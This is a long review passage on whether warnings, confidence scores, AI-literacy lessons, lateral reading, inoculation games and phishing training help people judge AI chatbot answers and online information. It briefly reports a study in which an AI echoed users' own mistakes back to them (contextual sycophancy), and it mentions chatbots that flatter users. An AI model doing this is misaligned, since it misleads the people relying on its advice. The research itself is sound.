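Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos introduced this approach to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, might delay the advice or ask people to decide for themselves first. In their experiment, people made decisions about nutrition with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong, and the forcing functions reduced over-reliance.

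Bo and colleagues later tested forced effort without a delay, by implying answers instead of stating them. On the logic questions, readers had to work out which option the reasoning supported. They followed wrong advice much less often. They also followed right advice less often, and their overall reliance improved, but neither of these two changes was statistically significant.

In the jar task, having to do the last step of the calculation themselves put many readers off. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. Their d′ stayed at about 0.3, so the extra work raised their threshold for accepting advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to the question. Some readers probably skipped the calculation and kept their own estimate,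 as expected when checking takes effort.

These results may understate the effect of a pause. Everyone in the experiment, including the group without an aid, had to answer alone before seeing any advice, which is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. However, more time did not reliably lead to better decisions. The warning took hardly any extra time and was the only aid that significantly improved reliance.

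### Conversational tone and an optional check

A chatbot's conversational style can work against these aids. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each asked one question from a list and got a false answer, in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people feeling less as though they were dealing with a machine, since people tend to see machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

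Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others got a button for checking the answer, which was either optional or required before they could go on. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half used the button when it was optional, and that trust fell only among people who clicked it, not among those who just saw the icon.

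Every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether checking a true answer makes people trust it more, as it should. The people who chose to click may also have been more suspicious to begin with.

The share of people who would check in everyday use is probably lower than "nearly half", since each participant had only one answer to check and a button for doing it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 39% of people opened a link on at least one of four questions. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm tone made people agree with wrong answers more often, and that access to fact-checking tools did not stop people from relying on the chatbot. Some users always checked and others never did. If this is typical, an optional button mainly serves people who would check anyway, and improving it may do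 little for the rest.

### What remains without the aid

Sources and calibrated confidence scores have the best evidence for raising discernment, and descriptions of a system's weak spots may also raise it. General warnings and forced effort mostly raise the threshold for accepting an answer, except perhaps where a second look is enough to find the error. One-sided explanations mostly lower that threshold. The most effective aids provide information about the specific answer being judged, and people lose that information when the aid is removed, so someone who has used a chatbot with good confidence scores for a year may be no better at judging one without them.

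Few of the experiments tested whether people can learn to check consistently. Bo and colleagues ran no follow-up, and suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent warning. Vicente and Matute come closer, because their participants read a warning only at the start and later sorted 25 more samples with the AI switched off. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning still made fewer of the AI's typical mistakes, about 14% compared with 28% for those who had not. In the third, the figures were 15% and 24%, not a significant difference, and people who had never used the AI made 6%. This part of the test measured whether people had adopted the AI's mistake, not whether they would still question its advice, and the whole session lasted about 15 minutes.

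*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 participants for a month. They judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. The group was small and the task was judging news rather than a chatbot's answers, but the result suggests that people can get worse at judging for themselves when an aid does it for them.

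## Classroom and training trials on checking AI answers

Teaching people to check AI answers should help them even when the screen shows no warning or confidence score. Most such teaching is called AI literacy, which covers knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. Most trials of it have been small and ended within days, and only some measured how people treated right answers as well as wrong ones.

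### Reading about ChatGPT

The simplest lesson is a short text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading how ChatGPT predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Immediately afterwards, all the students saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

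Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. Taken at face value, the averages mean that the text made students stricter but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, lowering their d′ from about 0.73 to 0.37.

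Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too, but they did accept fewer, by 7 percentage points. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so a general aversion remains plausible. The trial would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall.

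The time students took also suggests a shift in threshold. Students who spent longer on wrong answers rejected more of them, and the same was true of right answers. After rejecting a wrong answer, students chose the right one from four options in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which texts worked better. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short caution that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. People may trust the simulated systems in such experiments differently than they trust ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's caution also named a particular weakness, which gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

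### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. It explained how chatbots work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Unknown to the pupils, half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The table compares the two groups.

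| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final answers, points out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group's verdicts on the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor. Unlike the Estonian students, they did not become much more likely to reject good answers. Their d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was higher than the other group's (0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. That would be useful in itself, since many students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an assistant they distrusted.

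The trial has two serious weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually. The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, and those classes may have been better at science from the start. Also, 27 of the pupils who attended, roughly a quarter, missed the test. If they were less motivated than the rest, the workshop looks more effective than it was. This could explain the one-point difference in final scores, but probably not the whole difference in follow-up questions.

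A follow-up question is also a weak check, because the same chatbot answers it. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, so it provides little evidence of whether pupils would look up a doubtful date.

Training can also improve the AI's answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people complete ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI. The AI tended to repeat mistakes from the user's own ranking. Training people to write prompts that counter this improved the advice, but it still contained some of their mistakes.

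### Telling compared with practising

The Estonian and French trials differed in the pupils' age, the task and the length of the lesson, and the French workshop included a good deal of explanation as well as practice. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that practice works and explanation doesn't. None of these trials compared an explanation with practice of the same length.

A better argument for practice is that many people already know what they would learn from the explanation. The Estonian students who read the full text did not report learning more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, perhaps because they already knew them. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) knew that AI can be "deceptively confident", yet most of them still relied on intuition to spot errors instead of checking systematically.

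Longer training does not fully protect people from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

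That is a large loss for people with so much training, but every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then a practice case in which students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a discussion led by teachers, who could tell students where the AI had misled them.

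Merely asking people to judge an AI's output may teach them little. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu ran a small trial, reported in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, in which ten physicians had to say for each of 20 cases whether the AI's list of ten diagnoses contained the right one. They were correct 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their own diagnoses were no more accurate than those of ten physicians who didn't have to judge the lists.

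### Practising on wrong answers

Users of a good chatbot see too few errors to learn from, but a teacher can supply as many as the class needs. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) had students in a data visualisation course work for a semester with a small, error-prone model that ran on their own laptops. They randomly assigned the students to one of three routines: thinking through each task before consulting the model, evaluating its output against course materials, or using it freely.

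Among the 42 students who completed all the surveys, those who thought first ended up giving the model the lowest average credibility rating, 5.65, compared with 6.22 for those who had to evaluate its output and 6.60 for those who used it freely. Only the difference between the first and last of these groups was significant. Ratings from the students who used the model freely rose over the semester, even though they had the same poor model as the others. Encountering errors is evidently not enough if nothing makes students notice them. Jones and colleagues similarly found that a bad record lowered reliance only among people who received feedback.

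Islam and colleagues measured what students thought of the model, not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. Lower trust was reasonable for a model this weak, but students may also come to trust better models less. After seeing a small model's errors, one student wrote, "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate," although larger models generally make fewer errors. A course that uses a weak model should probably let students try a strong one on the same questions.

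The way a teacher plants errors can affect what children learn from them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool with which children write instructions for their own chatbots. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, the tool secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, and it stopped once the instructions improved. Children may learn from this that fluent answers can be false, but they may also learn that good instructions prevent errors. That isn't always true, since a chatbot can answer a clear question about a registration deadline with last year's date. Planting errors at random and revealing them afterwards would avoid teaching children that good instructions are enough.

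Outside the classroom, people who have encountered AI errors report checking more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented court cases rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The errors may have taught students to check, but the difference could also arise without any learning, because students who check more find more invented cases.

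A much larger trial, described in Xiong (2026), *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, could help settle whether practice improves judgement. It involved 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. The students worked through career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. Random assignment determined which classes could use a chatbot and which received prompts to review the evidence, compare alternatives and update their decision. The prompts became shorter each session until only a final cue remained.

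Once the prompts were gone, the students who had trained with AI responded to ten pieces of AI advice. Some of it was sound, and the rest contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students got credit only if they took a suitable action, reached a suitable judgement and explained it adequately, so anyone who rejected everything would have done badly. Comparing students who had practised with AI without the prompts to those who had received them would show whether guided practice is better than practice alone.

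Xiong finished collecting data in May 2026, but the registry entry from August contains no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. Any results will need careful reading because the trial was registered late and dropout was uneven. Xiong registered it only after it had ended, so readers cannot confirm from the entry which outcomes were the main ones from the start. In one of the tests of AI advice, 114 of the 120 students who had trained with AI and prompts took part, compared with 103 of the 120 who had trained with AI alone.

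*Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 979 computer science students. Despite its size, the trial does not show whether people can learn to check AI answers, because the training covered writing prompts instead.

### Knowing about AI and judging oneself

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they do with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of the law school admission test experiments that HIIT described. In it, 246 people solved 20 problems with AI. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, they scored three points higher than people in general do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. A second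 study with 452 people found the same.

Nobody received AI lessons, so this doesn't show that lessons make people overconfident. Neuroscience News describes the more literate users as people who considered themselves AI-literate. Someone who tends to overrate their abilities will probably overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test score, and that alone could produce the correlation.

The size of the overestimate also depends on the AI. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Anyone who copied that model's answers and expected full marks would have estimated their score accurately without having learned to judge whether an answer was right.

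The result suggests that trainers shouldn't measure success by asking people how much they know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group. They may have learned more, but that doesn't necessarily change what people do with an answer. Among Clerc and colleagues' pupils, self-ratings about AI had practically no correlation with the quality of their final answers (0.01).

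### Losing the skills that checking needs

Even the effects of good training may fade if people then let AI do the work. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a study of news headlines, is often cited as evidence of this. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Unaided accuracy fell by 15.3 points across sessions, but this figure needs caution because it covers only the judgements people made right after using the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of a session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

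Tiredness or a short-lived habit of leaning on the AI could therefore explain much of the fall. No group did the same task without AI, so some of the fall might also have happened anyway. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly moved, so people had clearly become more willing to accept fakes.

The study is also discouraging about teaching. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so it always argued for the truth, with evidence. In effect, participants practised on twelve items and received accurate feedback with reasons, yet they did not get better at judging new ones. People did somewhat better afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, but this was one of many correlations the researchers examined.

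*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, with or without help from GPT-5, and then three more alone. Those who had used AI for about ten minutes solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for those who never had it. The first experiment found a larger difference, 57% against 73%, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably missed more of them in the AI group, where people could pass by copying the AI's answers.

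The AI group may have missed practice rather than lost a skill, because the others had just worked through 11 problems themselves. In the first experiment, the AI group also gave up more often, skipping 20% of the last problems compared with 11% for the others. Either way, they were less able to work out the right answer themselves, which is the best protection against a wrong one.

Scores on the final problems varied with how people used the AI. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had it. Participants who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%. The AI can hardly have caused their higher score, so part of the difference between the groups must come from the kind of people in them, and the results don't clearly show that asking for hints helps.

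Some people also worry that using AI weakens professional skills. In a 2025 study mentioned by MIT News, doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it.

### How long training lasts

Among the trials above that taught people to judge chatbot answers and have published results, the longest gap between a lesson and a test was two days. Xiong included a delayed test, at most about five and a half weeks after the last session, but it measured how students made decisions alone, without AI advice.

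One trial with a longer follow-up measured memory rather than checking. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* that the ChatGPT group remembered less. This bears on checking only indirectly, in that people who remember less about a subject have less to compare an answer with.

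*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes how to test whether the effects of practice last. Researchers would randomly assign people to different kinds of practice or to an unrelated activity of the same length, then test them again later on new questions. According to the paper, even a test after a week does not establish an effect over months. An early test can serve as extra practice, so some participants should take only the late one.

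Long follow-ups are also difficult because the right amount of checking changes with the tools. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to check every reference that a chatbot generates from memory, but only a quarter of the details that a research tool extracts directly from a paper. This is close to calibrated scepticism, and far more useful than a general instruction to be careful. But if chatbots stop inventing references, a student who still checks every one a year later will be wasting time, even though they are doing what the course taught. A good follow-up would therefore have to test whether people can adjust their checking to a new error rate, as well as whether they still check.

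## Trials that taught people to doubt websites, headlines and emails

Long before chatbots, teachers showed students how to vet websites, psychologists taught people to recognise manipulative news, and employers trained staff to spot fraudulent emails. Researchers have tested these programmes on thousands of people at a time and followed some participants for more than a year, whereas the longest published follow-up of a lesson on judging chatbot answers lasted two days. The older trials are therefore the best available evidence on whether such lessons last and whether people check without being asked.

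### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page to see what others say about its source. Professional fact-checkers do this almost at once. Most other people, including historians and university students, stay on the page and judge it by its design, its web address or how sensible the text seems. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose website describes it as a non-profit working to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that big food companies back it. Education Week (2023) adds that Mars and Coca-Cola have since left the group, which a visitor would not learn from the institute's site.

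In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons in a school district's government classes. Of about 500 students, half took the new lessons and half had their usual ones. Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) identifies the district as Lincoln, Nebraska. In one new lesson, the class looked at the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, a respected charity whose plain site has a .com address and asks for money. They then looked at a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with over 280,000 followers. American regulators had warned him and his company three times about illegal health claims. Students judging by appearances might distrust the charity and believe the doctor, so the lesson taught them when to trust a source as well as when to doubt one.

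Andrews reports that by the end of the semester, students who had taken the lessons had doubled their own earlier scores on a test of judging online sources, but still earned only half of the possible points. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a summary by the research group, Digital Inquiry Group, says that the randomised analysis also found significant growth in the classes that had the lessons.

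The test was less balanced than the lesson. In at least four of its tasks the right response was doubt, for example about a climate website sponsored by fossil fuel companies, or an anonymous photo said to show flowers damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. A student who had merely become suspicious of everything could have gained points on these tasks. General suspicion would not have helped with two other tasks, which asked which of two sources was more trustworthy. One pair was a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a page with a Duke University address that actually carried a National Rifle Association polemic.

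A larger trial in Canada found similar gains (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). It followed 2,278 school students through a course called CTRL-F, which also taught them to check individual claims and trace information to its original context. Students who took the course read laterally more than students in comparable classes that had not. CIVIX, the organisation behind the course, reports in *The Evidence* that students read laterally 11% of the time before it and 59% of the time a week after it.

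*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources, 14 of them on lateral reading. Lateral reading lessons improved results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, compared with 0.42 for all the lessons together. Effects varied so widely that a new study of such lessons could plausibly find anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

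The lessons also changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). Some people apparently learn to look up a source but not to draw the right conclusion from what they find. A course will therefore look more successful if evaluators count searches rather than correct verdicts.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Inoculation takes its name from vaccines. People meet a weakened form of a manipulation technique, such as a fake expert or a headline written to cause outrage, so that they will recognise the technique later. The lesson can be a text, a short video or a game. In *Bad News*, the best-known game, players take the role of someone who spreads false stories to win followers.

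Early studies found that people rated fake news as less reliable after playing games such as *Bad News*. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) objected that players might have become more inclined to call any news false, not better at telling true from fake, and that comparing average ratings had not separated the two. They reanalysed the data using signal detection theory and found that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, made people answer "false" more often for all news, including true stories, without improving their ability to tell true from fake.

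Four teams repeated an early experiment on the game *Bad News*, with more true tweets in the test. Playing the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones.

Inoculation researchers have replied in two ways. One was to change the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues acknowledge in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that the games might have unintended effects, and they found that adding exercises with feedback improved players' discernment. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback changed only how much students trusted the chatbot overall. Practice on many separate headlines may teach people more about the differences between true and false ones.

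In the other reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis, which covered only eight studies.

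More data can reveal a small improvement that eight studies would miss, so the two analyses may not conflict on discernment. They do conflict on suspicion, since one found a clear rise in "false" answers and the other found none. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the larger analysis, are prominent inoculation researchers. A reanalysis by people with no stake in either answer would be welcome, though their involvement is no reason to dismiss the analysis. For now, inoculation in general seems likely to improve discernment somewhat, but it is much less certain that *Bad News* does so without added feedback.

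Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found the same side effect in three other common remedies: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Skepticism* (2024) tested them on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information less credible.

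How much this matters depends on how much of what people read is true. The University of Zurich's account of the study says reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. If 95 of every 100 stories a person sees are true, and a lesson makes them disbelieve an extra 4% of true and false stories alike, they will reject 19 more true stories for each additional false one.

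The effect of training seems to depend on what people learn to check. In an online experiment with 1,336 people, those who learned to look for warning signs in the content, such as odd formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed false news less and true news more. This is probably because many true stories also contain something odd, whereas a search can confirm a story as well as refute it.

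*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned lateral reading, which here meant investigating the news outlet, and another learned to search for the claim. Both groups showed small gains in discernment, some too small to distinguish from chance. Lateral reading mainly lowered trust in untrustworthy outlets, while searching for the claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. If that pattern is real, the two skills complement each other, and a course that taught only lateral reading would mostly teach people to doubt.

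### How long the effects last

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tracked how inoculation against misinformation wears off in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). Texts and videos could still be effective after a month, while the effect of games appeared to fade faster. Lewandowsky, who worked on the study, said in a University of Oxford statement that the effects were nearly the same for videos, games and texts, presumably referring to their initial strength.

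Short follow-up sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened its fading effect. This suggests that the effect fades largely because people forget what they learned. If so, a brief reminder every few weeks may do more good than a longer first lesson.

Lateral reading seems to last at least as long. CIVIX reports that students' use of it had not declined six weeks after the Canadian course ended, and Brodsky and colleagues found that the gains had held. But only 994 of the 2,278 students took the delayed test. If the classes that skipped it were less committed, the results may understate how much the skill faded.

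In the German trial, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group after two weeks, but discernment had improved in all the groups, including the one without a lesson. Judging sources in the first session may have been useful practice, or the later questions may have been easier. In a survey experiment on social media posts by Lara Marie Berger and Anna Kerkhof, people given a short media literacy lesson were still better than the control group at distinguishing false from correct information after two weeks, whereas fact-checks helped only with the stories they corrected.

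The longest follow-ups come from research on phishing, in which criminals send emails that pose as legitimate ones. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues review studies in which people did better on security quizzes straight after training but were back to their old level after four or five months. In one study they cite, the benefit was gone within a month.

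At most, these trials show that a single course can make people better at judging information for a month or two. None shows that the improvement lasts a year, and part of the evidence for the shorter period comes from people who were willing to return for another test.

### Whether people check without being asked

Nearly all of the tests above asked people to judge a source or a headline, which prompted them to be careful. They don't usually get such a prompt in ordinary life. Brodsky and colleagues found that students often said beforehand that they preferred some form of lateral reading, but rarely used it even when a test asked them to evaluate something. The course narrowed the gap between what they said and what they did. That is still far from showing that students will check websites at home, without a teacher or questionnaire to prompt them.

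Phishing trials come much closer to everyday conditions, because employers send fake phishing emails without warning and record who clicks. Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of these emails, sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on a link in a fake email was shown training. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and was either about phishing in general or about the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

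Training reduced clicks only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, about 12.0% of employees in the training groups clicked, compared with 13.8% in the group without training (1.7 percentage points before rounding). The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Training reduced clicks on a message about a login problem from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but made almost no difference to the vacation email.

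The hospital also required all employees to take general security training every year. Those who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last done it more than a year before.

One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only staff who clicked saw the training page, usually about a tenth of them in a given month. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training only 24% of the time. They were just as likely to complete it on later visits as on the first, so they had probably not grown tired of it. Staff had other work to do, whereas volunteers in the laboratory studies that had made phishing training look effective had set time aside for it, as much as 15 minutes in one case.

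The training seemed to help only people who finished an interactive exercise, which made them answer questions about a phishing email. Their odds of clicking later were 19% lower than those of people who got the exercise but did not finish it. Finishing a page of written advice did not help in this way, and people who finished several pages were more likely to click later. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence that the exercise itself helped, because if careful people were simply more likely to finish their training, those who finished the written advice should have done better too.

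That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Anyone could finish the written version by scrolling down and clicking a button, while the exercise required an answer to every question. The people who finished the exercise may therefore have already been more careful than those who finished the written version. To find out, the hospital would have had to require a randomly chosen group of employees to complete the exercise.

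Even a good training page would often have reached the wrong people. By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth. That is close to the figure of about 57% expected if every employee had a 10% chance of clicking each month. The mistakes were evidently not confined to a few careless employees, so training only people who have just clicked leaves out most of those who will click on the next email.

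Other workplace trials of phishing training have also been discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues in which 14,000 employees took part, and those who received training clicked on phishing links more often than those who did not. A later, smaller trial by Lain and colleagues found that training helped slightly, but emails warning of consequences for the next failure worked just as well. Training may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

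These results also do not show that anyone became more discerning. The hospital recorded clicks on fake phishing emails but not whether trained employees also ignored genuine messages from the personnel department, so some of the 1.7-point reduction could come from employees clicking on fewer links of any kind.

The phishing trials did not measure discernment, but of these programmes they provide the strongest evidence on unprompted behaviour. The effect in the hospital was much smaller than classroom trials would suggest. Lateral reading might do better under the same conditions, since its students had hours of teaching and the hospital's employees had seconds, but no one seems to have tested it by secretly watching what students do at home. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians, argues that lateral reading and similar strategies depend on students having the willpower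 to use them in the moment. It recommends helping students to rearrange what they see online so that they come across better information.

### What carries over to a chatbot's answer

The first rule of lateral reading is to stop studying the page and look elsewhere, and it applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Rereading an answer to see whether it sounds authoritative is much like judging a website by its layout.

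Lateral readers next ask who is behind a page and what they stand to gain, which is harder to do with a chatbot because its answers often have no visible author or source. Knowing that Anthropic makes Claude doesn't help the Michigan voter check the deadline, since the right dates and the wrong ones come from the same company. There is also usually no hidden sponsor to find, as there was with the food institute. The useful facts about a chatbot are how often it gets this kind of question wrong and whether it looked the answer up, and searching for its maker's reputation will seldom turn up either.

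When the chatbot does give links, lateral reading becomes useful again, because the user can find out who runs the cited page. But a reputable page can still lack what the chatbot attributed to it, as Oumi found with many of Google's AI Overviews. Someone trained only to vet sources might stop after seeing that a link leads to a government website, when they would also need to open it and find the date.

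Searching for the claim itself carries over best to chatbots, because it works whether or not the answer names a source, but there is less evidence for it. Fendt and colleagues left out studies that taught only claim-checking, so their figure of 0.55 is for checking sources, which chatbot users can do less often. The German trial tested claim searches directly and found small gains. Search pages have also changed since Wineburg and colleagues taught students to scan a list of results before clicking. An AI summary now often appears first, and a voter who reads only that has compared one AI's answer with another's.

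The usual form of inoculation carries over least to chatbot answers, because it teaches people to notice fake experts, emotional language and other tricks, and a wrong registration deadline contains none of them. It could help against a chatbot that flatters the user or that someone has instructed to persuade. For ordinary errors, the useful methods are practice with feedback and short reminders afterwards, which Leder and Maertens and their colleagues tested. A course could apply both to chatbot answers, provided it included plenty of correct ones.

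Phishing resembles everyday chatbot use more closely than any classroom test does, because the bad item arrives among many good ones while the person is busy with something else. But a suspicious email usually contains some clue, such as an odd sender's address, and the hospital's employees who clicked learned of their mistake at once. A chatbot user may get neither a clue nor immediate feedback. The range from 2% to 31% is another reason for caution, because it suggests that how plausible a mistake looks can matter more than whether the reader has been trained.

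Before the main trial, Wineburg and colleagues ran a pilot with 441 students. Their main conclusion was that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they gave more of the lessons to lateral reading. For chatbots, the equivalent might be to teach people a single routine for facts that matter, in which they search for the claim, skip the AI summary, and open the page of whoever is responsible for the information. For the Michigan voter, that is the state's election website.

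## Research on habits and attention: what keeps a check going

A voter who learns in October to look up deadlines on the election office's website still has to do it the following spring, when they're in a hurry and the chatbot's date looks fine. A checking habit could help, because it doesn't depend on feeling suspicious and applies equally to welcome and unwelcome answers.

### How a habit forms

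A habit forms when someone repeats a response to the same cue until the cue alone triggers it. People who start flossing after brushing their teeth have to decide to do it every evening at first, but some weeks later they reach for the floss without thinking. Psychologists call this automaticity. A reward soon after the response, even one as small as a clean feeling, helps strengthen the link between cue and response.

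The best-known estimate of how long a habit takes to form comes from Phillippa Lally and colleagues' *How Are Habits Formed* (2010). They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day after a fixed cue, such as breakfast, and to rate how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly, then levelled off. The median time to get within 5% of this plateau was 66 days, but the range was 18 to 254.

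According to The Behavioral Scientist's *How Long Does It Take to Form a Habit?*, the 66-day figure comes only from the 39 participants, 48% of those with adequate data, whose ratings followed the expected curve. The others had typically repeated the behaviour less often. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are projections. The British Psychological Society adds that the results depended on people's ability to report how automatic their own behaviour was. It also concludes from the study that missing a day or two does little harm.

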